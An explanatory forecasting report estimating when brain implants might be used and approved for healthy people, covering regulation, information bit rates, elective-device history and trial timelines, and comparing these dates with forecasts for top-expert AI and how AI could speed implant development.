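The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers six groups of products with no medical purpose. They include contact lenses, fillers, liposuction equipment, products that surgeons insert to modify anatomy, and brain stimulators that send currents or magnetic fields through the skull. An implant that only records brain activity does not clearly belong to any of the six, though the European Commission can add groups to protect health. If a company sold the same implant for paralysis and for enhancement, it would have to meet both the medical and the non-medical requirements.

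The maker of a listed product has to show that the device performs as claimed, rather than that it has a clinical benefit. The product must also present no risk, or no more than the maximum acceptable risk consistent with a high level of protection. A company could not justify a 1% chance of permanent harm by showing how much users enjoy the implant. If the Commission added enhancement BCIs to the list, makers could fairly easily prove that the devices work, but might find it close to impossible for years to prove that they are safe enough.

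China's national ethics guidelines for BCI research, issued in February 2024, are more open to enhancement. They put medical uses first but allow some exploration of non-medical ones, such as regulating attention, sleep and memory. This exploration must follow strict rules and have a clear benefit. The guidelines do not authorise anyone to sell devices for these purposes.

Conventus Law's *China Clears World's First Invasive Brain-Computer Interface For Commercial Use* describes Chinese rules that could provide another opening. Since 1 May 2026, researchers working on "biomedical new technologies", a category that includes BCIs, have been able to start early clinical studies without prior government approval, after review by their own institution and registration with the National Health Commission. But a product with a defined form must still go through the approval route for the highest-risk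 devices, as NEO did, before it can be sold. It's unclear how much BCI research can use the lighter track. China also wants two or three globally influential BCI companies by 2030, which gives officials a reason to help. This makes China a plausible place for an early study in a healthy volunteer, though it is a less obvious place for early sales.

### What a healthy person would gain over hands and voice

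*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) makes the best-known argument against a large gain. It estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, counting only differences that matter to the task, so hitting a key harder adds nothing. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, the figure used earlier for speech. At that rate, an expert typist who types two words, or ten characters, a second produces 10 bits a second, and a person speaking at a comfortable 160 words a minute produces about 13.

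An implant can only help if people are limited by the speed of their fingers and tongue. Zheng and Meister test this with competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. One record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solved it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second, with little need for fast movement. Blindfolded solvers tend to spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, but studying should take far less time if muscles were the bottleneck.

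The cuber also has to memorise what he sees, which might slow him down. And 10 bits a second is a rough figure, as measurements range from about 5 for memorising binary digits to 18 for memorising a deck of cards, 28 to 45 for reading, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects in half-second bursts. Speech measured 39 bits a second in a study of 17 languages, but that study used less of the surrounding context to calculate the information in each syllable than the one-bit-per-character estimate does. Mixing the two methods would make the same speech look three times as fast under one as under the other.

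At one bit per character throughout, the comparison is:

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Average keyboard typing | 52 | 4.3 |
| Fastest published speech implant, errors ignored | 78 | 6.5 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Speaking | 160 | 13 |

An implant that reached the speed of speech would therefore triple an average typist's output but be no faster for someone willing to talk to a computer. Musk expects much higher speeds. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, recorded in 2024, he suggested 100 or 1,000 bits a second, and perhaps a megabit a second within five years. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, which is 100,000 times slower than a megabit a second, and that he could just use a telephone instead.

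Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate" than the estimate. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, summarise a later comment in which he and Pruszynski argue that unconscious control of movement occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. This is a good objection to 10 bits a second as a limit on the whole person, but it does little to support Musk's claim about deliberate communication, where Sauerbrei found Zheng and Meister's case convincing.

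It does leave room for an implant that controls something like a body. Matt Angle of Paradromics supplies some arithmetic in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Describing the posture of 14 groups of joints, with ten positions each, ten times a second takes

14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

Operating an extra robotic arm might use a small part of that capacity. But a healthy person's brain already uses it to control the body, and nobody knows how much is left over.

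Angle accepts that people make decisions slowly but still defends high-bandwidth implants, because people care about experience as well as output. He imagines a game in which a player sees a cat or a dog and throws a basketball into the left or right hoop. Each throw conveys only one bit, but a player who just told a robot "left" would miss the fun. Angle's company is developing such implants, so he has an interest in the conclusion. He is surely right about people who have lost their sight or movement, but healthy people can already have this experience without an implant.

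Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes an objection that nobody can yet dismiss. All the measurements come from people acting through an ordinary body, so a faster internal stream of plans or meanings could exist without showing up in them. Jiang doubts that such a stream would help much. A word can be active in the brain because the person is about to say it, has just read it, or has decided not to say it. The user has to choose and confirm a message before it counts as theirs, which takes time. Better prediction can reduce the number of choices, though phone keyboards already do some of this. Jiang expects real early gains from more electrodes, followed by diminishing returns. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering" may be able to get round the limit on conscious thought.

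Smaller benefits are more plausible. An implant could let someone write silently in a meeting or with both hands full. It might also shorten reaction times. A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to travel from the motor cortex to the hand, and the muscle needs a few tens of milliseconds more to build up force. Bypassing both might save 50 milliseconds of a typical reaction time of 200 to 250, which a competitive gamer would notice. But some competing devices need no surgery. Since September 2025 Meta has sold a wristband that reads the electrical activity of the muscles, and in published tests a similar device let people write about 21 words a minute by moving a finger as if holding a pen.

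### Memory and reasoning

There is no evidence from healthy people that an implant can improve memory or thinking, which would be a much larger benefit than a faster cursor.

The closest evidence on whether implants could improve healthy memory comes from people with epilepsy who had temporary electrodes for medical reasons, and the results are mixed. In 2016, Jacobs and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus and nearby cortex, which are central to memory, in 49 patients and found that memory got worse. In 2018, Ezzyat and colleagues stimulated a different area only when a decoder predicted that the patient would fail to store a word, and recall improved by about 15%. Hampson and colleagues replayed patterns derived from each patient's own hippocampus and reported that memory improved by about a third in a small group. Many people with epilepsy have impaired memories, so the stimulation may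 have partly repaired a deficit, and a healthy memory might have less room to improve.

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) had a similar false start. In 2008, doctors stimulating a man's hypothalamus to treat obesity found that it triggered vivid memories and improved his scores on some memory tests. This led to a trial in 42 people with mild Alzheimer's disease, which found no overall benefit after a year.

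Uploading a skill is even further away. Jiang explains that a pattern of activity copied from one pianist's cortex would have to fit another person's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes, which become coordinated only through practice. Stimulation might make practice more efficient. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could one day write facts or abstract knowledge into the brain, and nobody has shown that one can.

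### A rough sum for one user

A healthy person who types for an hour a day at average speed writes about 3,100 words. An implant working at 78 words a minute would produce the same text in 40 minutes, if its errors could be removed. Over ten years, the 20 minutes saved each day would add up to about 1,200 hours, or 76 waking days.

On the other side, assume a 1% chance of permanent harm, and suppose that the harm would take away a fifth of the value of the person's next 50 years. The expected loss is

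0.01 × 0.2 × 50 years = 0.1 years, or about 37 days

Two weeks of recovery bring the cost to 51 days. Against typing, the implant comes out 25 days ahead.

But the same person could dictate the words at 150 a minute in 21 minutes. The implant is then 19 minutes a day slower, and would be a bad choice even if the surgery were perfectly safe. Different assumptions would change the comparison, since the harm might be worse, a replacement would add a second operation, and someone who can't talk at work would put a low value on dictation. For most healthy people, though, the implant's main problem at present is that a microphone works better.

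### What happened with other elective devices

The FDA has approved risky procedures for people who could have managed without them, so a healthy user's small medical need does not rule out approval. But brain and nerve implants have spread to healthy users much less than those procedures have.

| Technology | First human use | First US approval | Use without a disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser eye surgery | 1988, on a sighted eye | 1995 | Elective from the start, though users have a refractive error |
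| Breast implants | 1962 | 2000 (saline), 2006 (silicone) | Elective from the start |
| Cochlear implants | 1961 | 1984 | None approved in 42 years |
| Deep brain stimulation | 1987 | 1997 | None approved in 29 years |

Laser eye surgery is the most encouraging case. Its patients were mostly healthy people who could have worn glasses. In 1988 Marguerite McDonald reshaped the cornea of a normally sighted eye that surgeons were about to remove because of cancer, so the patient risked little. The FDA approved the laser seven years later. Surgeons were already using approved lasers off-label for a newer technique, LASIK, when the agency first approved a laser for it in 1998. Side effects did not stop approval or demand. In later FDA-backed studies, up to 46% of patients without visual symptoms before surgery reported at least one, such as halos or glare, three months afterward, but fewer than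 1% had a lot of difficulty with everyday activities because of them.

Laser eye surgery is only loosely comparable to a brain implant. It takes minutes and leaves no device in the body, and patients notice the benefit the next day. Short-sightedness is also a measurable defect, so regulators can check how well the surgery corrects it.

Breast implants show that the FDA will approve permanent devices for an entirely subjective benefit. But women had already been receiving them for 14 years when Congress gave the agency its main powers over devices in 1976, an advantage no BCI will have. In 1992 the FDA restricted silicone implants to reconstruction and controlled studies while it waited for safety data. When it approved them for cosmetic use in 2006, it required each of the two makers to follow about 40,000 women for ten years, while Neuralink has more than 30 participants.

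Cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve, are much closer to a BCI. The FDA first approved one in 1984 for profoundly deaf adults, then extended approval to young children in 1990 and to people with one deaf ear in 2019. Users now include people with considerable remaining hearing. But nobody markets them to people who hear well, because natural hearing is better and the operation can damage it. Use of DBS has likewise expanded from tremor to Parkinson's disease, dystonia, obsessive-compulsive disorder and epilepsy, but not to healthy people.

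These four cases suggest that an implant can spread to milder disorders for decades without reaching healthy people. Laser surgery and breast implants reached healthy customers because they offered something those customers wanted and couldn't get as conveniently elsewhere. Botox is one example of a drug that moved from medical to elective use. The FDA approved it for eye-muscle disorders in 1989 and for frown lines 13 years later, in 2002. Unlike an implant, however, Botox requires only an injection and wears off in months.

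### Kennedy's implant in his own brain

One healthy person has already had a BCI implanted. By 2014 Philip Kennedy, who had led the first human implants, could no longer get FDA permission to use his electrode in new patients, partly because he could not supply the safety data the agency wanted on the substances in the electrode's glass cone. He also wanted to study speech in someone who could still talk, because he needed to match brain signals to spoken sounds. In June that year, aged 66, he paid a surgeon in Belize to implant the electrodes in his own speech-related cortex.

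The operation took more than eleven hours. Kennedy woke unable to speak properly, apparently because of swelling in his brain, and recovered over the following weeks. In a second operation that autumn, the surgeon added electronics so that Kennedy could record from the electrodes. Back in Georgia, he recorded dozens of neurons while he said, and then imagined saying, individual sounds and short phrases. The incision over the electronics never closed completely. After a few weeks of recording, he had to have the electronics removed at a local hospital, but the electrodes stayed in his brain.

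Kennedy got useful data but no new ability. His case shows what can happen when a determined person goes around the regulator, but a single operation is little evidence of the risk with a modern device. He lost his speech for a time because the electrodes were in a working part of his brain. The same complication might have gone almost unnoticed in a participant who could not speak. The dates below exclude him because they are for the first time a company puts its device in a healthy customer or volunteer, and he was an inventor experimenting on himself.

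### Seo's forecast

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'* quotes DJ Seo, Neuralink's president, as telling a 2025 conference in Seoul that someone "otherwise healthy" would get a Neuralink "in about three to four years". Reuters reported on a talk he gave in the city shortly before October of that year, so the forecast points to late 2028 or 2029. By May 2026 the IBTimes UK article described this as a confirmed plan for healthy people by 2030, though Seo had said only that the company was "currently envisioning" such a world.

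The forecast is less far-fetched than most of Musk's. It would come true if just one healthy person received an implant, even if the FDA had not approved the device for sale. Neuralink already has trials in four countries, any of which might authorise a small study, and the company would easily find volunteers.

Still, Seo's timeline is very tight. In the middle estimate given earlier, the FDA approves Neuralink's implant for ALS in about January 2031, so Seo's healthy recipient would get one more than a year before the first ordinary patient. Regulators would have to allow this based on data from perhaps a hundred trial participants, few of them followed for more than two years. Neuralink's record is another reason to doubt his date. For Musk's forecasts from 2019 to 2022 that proved too early, the actual wait was 1.6 to 3.3 times the longest he had allowed. Multiplying Seo's four years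 by the same factors gives a date between early 2032 and late 2038. Seo may be a better forecaster than Musk, but there is too little evidence to tell.

### Dates for elective use

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| First healthy recipient | November 2029 | November 2033 | May 2046 |
| Approved enhancement use | August 2034 | November 2040 | November 2056 |

The early date for a first healthy recipient assumes that LINK enrols all its participants in 12 months and follows them for another 12, ending in November 2028. It also assumes that Neuralink then takes a year to get permission for a very small study, probably outside the United States, from a regulator that accepts LINK's results without waiting for the FDA to approve the device. The resulting date is close to the latest that Seo's forecast allows.

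The middle date assumes that regulators first want good evidence that the risk of permanent harm is below 1%, which takes about 300 recipients with no such harm. Starting from 30 recipients and adding five a month, Neuralink would reach 300 in May 2031. Another year of follow-up and 18 months to plan and authorise the study bring the date to November 2033. If Neuralink operated on ten people a month instead, the date would be 27 months earlier.

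In the late case, approval for paralysis comes in May 2032, and regulators want the risk of permanent harm shown to be below 0.1% before they allow surgery on healthy people. Showing this takes about 3,000 recipients. If Neuralink implanted 400 people a year, as NeuroPace did with its epilepsy implant, it would reach that number in late 2039. Five years of follow-up and the same 18 months of planning bring the date to May 2046. A single case of permanent harm during that time would delay it further.

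Approved enhancement use needs a second set of assumptions, because a company has to show a regulator that healthy people benefit:

- **Early:** a year with the first volunteers, two years to enrol a larger trial, a year of follow-up and nine months of preparation and review, or 57 months in total.
- **Middle:** seven years. Laser eye surgery took that long from the first sighted eye to approval, and Neuralink would take the same time from its first patient in January 2024 to approval in January 2031.
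- **Late:** a five-year first study, followed by a pivotal trial and review as slow as the slow case for paralysis, or ten and a half years in total.

As a check on the middle date, Botox's 13-year gap, counted from January 2031, would put approval in 2044.

The first implant in a healthy person could easily come before its middle date. It requires only one volunteer, one willing surgeon and one permissive regulator, or an off-label operation on someone with a minor complaint such as a sore wrist. Approved enhancement use is more likely to come after its middle date, and may never come. All three of its dates depend on implants eventually doing something for healthy people that a keyboard, microphone or wristband can't, which no trial has yet shown.

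## AI forecasts from 2016 to 2026 set against the implant dates

In April 2017 Musk forecast that people with no disability would be able to use Neuralink's implant in eight to ten years, by 2027 at the latest. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. Together, these forecasts put elective implants at least 34 years before such machines. The order has since reversed, mainly because AI forecasts have moved much earlier.

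### What AI researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. It asked when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The team drew a curve from the several dates or probabilities each respondent gave, and the average curve reached 50% probability after 45 years.

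Some respondents were instead asked about full automation of labour, defined as the point "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable when people could build machines to do the work "better and more cheaply than human workers". The average curve for this question reached 50% probability after 122 years.

An older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), set a lower bar, a machine that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median estimate gave even odds of such a machine being developed around 2040 to 2050.

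Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) widened the survey to six publication venues for the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and kept the same core definitions. They told respondents to ignore aspects of a task "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as serving on a jury, and to consider "feasibility, not adoption". For the question about tasks, they also told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

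| Survey | Respondents | Even odds: every task | Even odds: every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date by which AI could do every task barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier within a single year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. During the same year, the FDA allowed Neuralink to begin human trials, and two university teams decoded speech at more than 60 words per minute.

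These dates are less exact than they look, because the answers depended on how the question was asked. In 2023, half the respondents named the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. The first group's answers put even odds of machines being able to do every task 17 years away, and the second group's put them 34 years away. The form of the question changed the forecast more than a year of rapid progress did. The 69-year gap between the forecast dates for all tasks and all occupations is even stranger, because a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes it.

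The 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, although their central date was 2047.

AI Impacts, the group behind these surveys, ran a fourth in 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) cites about 2054 as that survey's median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The 2023 survey's forecast for a similar achievement was 2050, the latest of the 39 tasks it covered. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes.

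That error of more than 20 years, on the task the researchers thought hardest, makes their 2047 date difficult to trust. The date also covers physical work, such as wiring a house. The comparison with implants uses an easier target, top-expert AI, which outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The same researchers would presumably have expected top-expert AI sooner.

### Forecasts in November 2026

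The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. When the group published the scenario, it considered 2027 the most likely year, but its median dates were somewhat later.

The group has changed its dates considerably since then. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

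In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of top-expert AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

Their main new evidence came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes how METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. METR tracked the company's models on an index that combines many tests. Scores had been rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and rose by about 29 a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. That gives

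1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. In August even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. It matters because of the possible feedback: better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would first exist. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing which experiments to run.

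| What they extended | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| How much each gain in test scores speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

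Several of these methods use the same company's data or the same METR estimate, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The full model also gave a later date when the group required it to match the smaller speed-up of about 1.2 times in May 2026.

Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported on 19 November that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

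### The case for later dates

The best argument against a date as early as 2027 is that it depends heavily on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. The factor of 1.9 has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. At 1.1, with the same 80% share, AI would be speeding up progress by only 8%, and the case for a feedback loop already under way would mostly disappear. METR presents the 80% as a guess. It also concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change, but 凤凰网 notes that the public report omits the evidence for this. The estimate also covers only one company.

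A further problem is that most of the tests in METR's index have a clear goal and a checkable result. Top-expert AI would also have to outdo the best people at work where success is hard to define and takes years to show, such as running a company or choosing a scientific field to enter. Rapid gains on checkable tasks may carry over to that work, but the index cannot show that they do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, adds that leading tests often become too easy within two years and that test questions have leaked into training data.

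Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow, which would push the dates later still unless AI's own contribution made up for it.

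Most experts outside the AI companies have been more cautious too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time, which would be a big change but far from a world of top-expert AI. In early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, prediction markets and models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s for AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level or better. Estimates for top-expert AI would presumably be later.

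These cautious forecasts should be weighed against their poor recent record. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with results and found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025 and stood at 94% in September 2026.

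But the cautious forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP. Their worst misses were on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so the argument that harder-to-measure work will take longer could still be right. There is also reason to be cautious about the AI Futures Project's dates, which moved by about a year in three months, largely because of one report, and could move back because of another.

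Company leaders' forecasts suggest a rough correction. Todd found that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Lifland and colleagues were forecasting almost 14 months ahead, to the end of 2027. Multiplying that period by one to three gives a range from the end of 2027 to about April 2030. Lifland and colleagues are not company leaders and may be better forecasters, but the correction is at least based on recent AI forecasts.

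### Why the rates of progress can't be converted

Forecasts are opinions, so comparing them with measured progress is useful. The neuron trend in the table comes from neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording, who in 2011 examined five decades of recordings, mostly in animals.

| Measure | Level | Recent or long-run rate |
|---|---|---|
| People given long-term implants | 67 from 1998 to 2023 | About 2.6 a year until 2023, about 21 a year since |
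| Electrodes per device | 96 in 2004, 1,024 in 2024 | Doubling every 5.7 years |
| Neurons recorded at once | About 500 by 2017 | Doubling every 7.4 years |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 174 in November 2026 | About 14 points a year |
| Length of tasks AI can complete | 3 hours by April 2026, at 80% success | Doubling every 4 to 4.5 months |

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale to make its index. It reported the yearly gain in September 2026 and the record score, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. Task length is the time a skilled person would need for the same work. Todd gives the three-hour figure, which most forecasters had not expected before the end of 2026. The AI Futures Project estimated the doubling time, and at that pace tasks become six to eight times as long every year.

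Task length doubles 15 or 20 times as often as electrode counts do, but this doesn't mean AI is improving 15 or 20 times as fast as implants, because a doubling means something different in each row. Each doubling of electrodes adds only a fixed amount of cursor control, as the BrainGate data showed. Electrode count is also a poor measure of usefulness, since NEO went on sale with eight. The number of people implanted depends on permission to run trials as well as on the technology.

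The Epoch index has an arbitrary zero, like temperature in Celsius, so it has no doubling time. A model that scores 174 is not twice as capable as one that scores 87. Task length has a true zero, but nobody knows what length an AI would need to reach to replace an expert. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubt that any finite length marks the point at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. They also note that people disagree strongly about whether the trend will steepen, and so forecast very different dates.

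Neuron counts can't be converted into AI test scores, and even a conversion would not show which technology will arrive first. Enrolment, follow-up and review will take up most of the time before elective use, and doubling the number of electrodes would not shorten a 12-month follow-up.

The neuron trend does show how modest an early enhancement implant might be. If the number kept doubling every 7.4 years from 500 in April 2017, then by November 2040, the middle date for approved enhancement use, researchers could record

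500 × 2^(23.6 ÷ 7.4) ≈ 4,600 neurons

That is less than half a percent of the million that Neuralink's team once suggested an interface would need to change the world. A company might well beat a trend based mostly on animal research, but to reach the million it would have to exceed that trend by a factor of more than 200.

### The difference in years

The only unit the two technologies share is the calendar. The table therefore subtracts a date for top-expert AI from each implant date:

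difference = implant date − AI date

A positive number means AI comes first. The early AI date is December 2027, the end of the period to which Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance. The middle date is December 2028, based on Sentinel's forecast, although "superhuman AI" may not mean exactly the same thing as top-expert AI. The late date is December 2035, halfway through the decade that contained the central estimates from markets and computing models as of early 2026.

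The main figure in each cell uses the middle implant date. The range in brackets runs from the early implant date to the late one.

| | Early AI: December 2027 | Middle AI: December 2028 | Late AI: December 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for paralysis | +3.1 (+1.7 to +4.4) | +2.1 (+0.7 to +3.4) | −4.9 (−6.3 to −3.6) |
| First healthy recipient | +5.9 (+1.9 to +18.4) | +4.9 (+0.9 to +17.4) | −2.1 (−6.1 to +10.4) |
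| Approved enhancement use | +12.9 (+6.7 to +28.9) | +11.9 (+5.7 to +27.9) | +4.9 (−1.3 to +20.9) |

The middle estimate for approved enhancement use is November 2040, which is 11 years and 11 months after the middle AI date of December 2028. On these assumptions, a healthy person could first buy an approved implant almost 12 years after AI had overtaken the best human experts.

Readers who prefer the 2023 survey's date of 2047 can subtract another 12 years from every figure in the last column. The implant dates don't account for any help AI might give the companies developing the implants.

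### When elective implants would come first

With the early or middle AI date, AI comes first in every cell, including the one for paralysis. With the late AI date, elective implants come first in three cases:

- The first healthy recipient gets an implant on the early date, November 2029, about six years before top-expert AI.
- The first healthy recipient gets one on the middle date, November 2033, about two years before.
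- A regulator approves enhancement use on the early date, August 2034, 16 months before.

The closest dates are the early one for a healthy recipient and the middle one for AI, which are 11 months apart. If top-expert AI arrived in 2030 instead of 2028, one healthy volunteer could receive an implant first. Such a delay is easy to imagine and within the range that Todd's correction gives. The implant date is much harder to believe, because it requires the fastest plausible trial and a regulator willing to allow surgery on a healthy person soon afterwards. Even then, one volunteer in a small study would show that such an operation is possible, but would fall far short of Musk's hope that implants would let people keep up with AI.

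Approved enhancement use is the more important test, because only then could healthy people buy an implant. For it to come first, either the implant has to arrive very early and AI fairly late, or AI has to take until the 2040s. How likely is the second of these? Suppose that top-expert AI has the same chance h of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. The chance that it is still absent after t years is

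(1 − h)ᵗ

| Chance of arrival each year | Even odds by about | Still absent in November 2033 | Still absent in November 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Late 2028 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 10% | Mid-2033 | 48% | 23% |
| 5% | Mid-2040 | 70% | 49% |

The low end of Lifland and colleagues' range, 35% in almost 14 months, is about 31% a year, close to the top row. On their view, if approved enhancement use arrives on its middle date, the chance that it comes before AI is therefore less than 1%. The 10% row fits the view that top-expert AI will probably arrive in the early 2030s, and it still gives AI about a three in four chance of coming first. The 5% row gives each close to an even chance, but it requires AI progress to fall well behind even the central estimates of early 2026, which is hard to defend given the record of the past 18 months. A constant yearly chance is a crude assumption because progress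 might stall for a decade after an early failure, in which case the lower rows would be more accurate.

A deliberate pause could also delay AI without any technical obstacle. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Their 2027 forecast assumes no such pause or agreement. If a pause held until the mid-2030s, the first healthy person would receive an implant before the AI milestone, on the middle estimate. Approved enhancement use would come before it only if the pause lasted until the end of 2040.

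## What could shorten or lengthen the gap

If top-expert AI arrives before elective implants, as most current forecasts imply, people will presumably use it to develop them. That could bring the implants forward by years, though some parts of the path would hardly change.

### What AI can speed up

AI already trains the decoders, and it could take over much of the other desk work, including designing electrodes and chips, planning the surgical robot's route around blood vessels, and drafting a marketing application. Hardware development is slower because engineers still have to build each design and test it by soaking and bending it.

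Software can speed up only part of recruitment. It can search medical records for suitable patients, but a doctor still has to examine each volunteer, and the volunteer needs time to decide whether to have brain surgery. Healing can't be hurried much either, since the tissue around an electrode takes weeks to settle.

Long-term observation is the hardest part of the gap to shorten. Researchers can't learn how an electrode behaves in its fifth year without waiting that long, and recruiting more people only partly makes up for a shorter study. Following 300 people for five years and following 18,000 people for one month both give 1,500 person-years of experience, but the one-month study would reveal almost nothing about corrosion.

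The total time is therefore

new time = observation + (everything else ÷ speed-up)

Suppose the path from paralysis trials to elective use takes ten years, six of which are spent observing patients. If AI made the rest of the work ten times as fast, the path would still take 6 + 4 ÷ 10 = 6.4 years, and no further speedup of that work could bring the total below six.

The same calculation applies to the middle estimate for approved enhancement use, November 2040, which is 168 months after November 2026. The first 84 months consist of 54 for recruiting and operating, 12 for follow-up and 18 for planning. The other 84 come from a comparison with laser eye surgery and have no breakdown, so the table divides them in the same proportions as the early case: about 35 months of recruiting, 35 of observation and 14 of paperwork. If top-expert AI arrives in December 2028, 25 months of recruiting will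 already have passed, leaving 64 months of recruiting, 47 of observation and 32 of planning and paperwork.

| What AI speeds up from December 2028 | Months left | Approved enhancement use | Years after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 143 | November 2040 | 11.9 |
| Planning and paperwork, tenfold | 114 | June 2038 | 9.5 |
| The same, plus recruiting twofold | 82 | October 2035 | 6.9 |
| Planning, paperwork and recruiting, all tenfold | 57 | September 2033 | 4.7 |
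| The same, with observation time halved | 33 | September 2031 | 2.8 |

AI could thus cut the gap from about twelve years to three. The gap stays positive in every row because the speed-up starts only once top-expert AI exists. Implants could arrive before top-expert AI only if weaker systems provided most of the speed-up earlier.

The fourth row is already optimistic. Recruiting ten times as fast would mean operating on 50 trial participants a month, or 600 a year, while NeuroPace averaged about 400 operations a year with an approved product.

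Faster design could even cause delays. If regulators count safety experience separately for each version of the hardware, a company that switched to a better electrode in 2029 would have to restart its count of 300 recipients. But the table also assumes that a worthwhile enhancement implant will exist in time for the trials. Nobody has invented one yet, and AI might help more with that than with any step in the table.

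### Amodei's argument and the reply about trials

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the best-known case for a large speed-up. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but he has also worked as a neuroscientist, building probes to study small groups of neurons. He expects "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, to deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

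Amodei claims that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If progress is limited by a shortage of ingenuity, millions of AI researchers working in parallel could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. Amodei applies this argument to neuroscience too, and lists finer measurement and control of neurons among the routes to progress.

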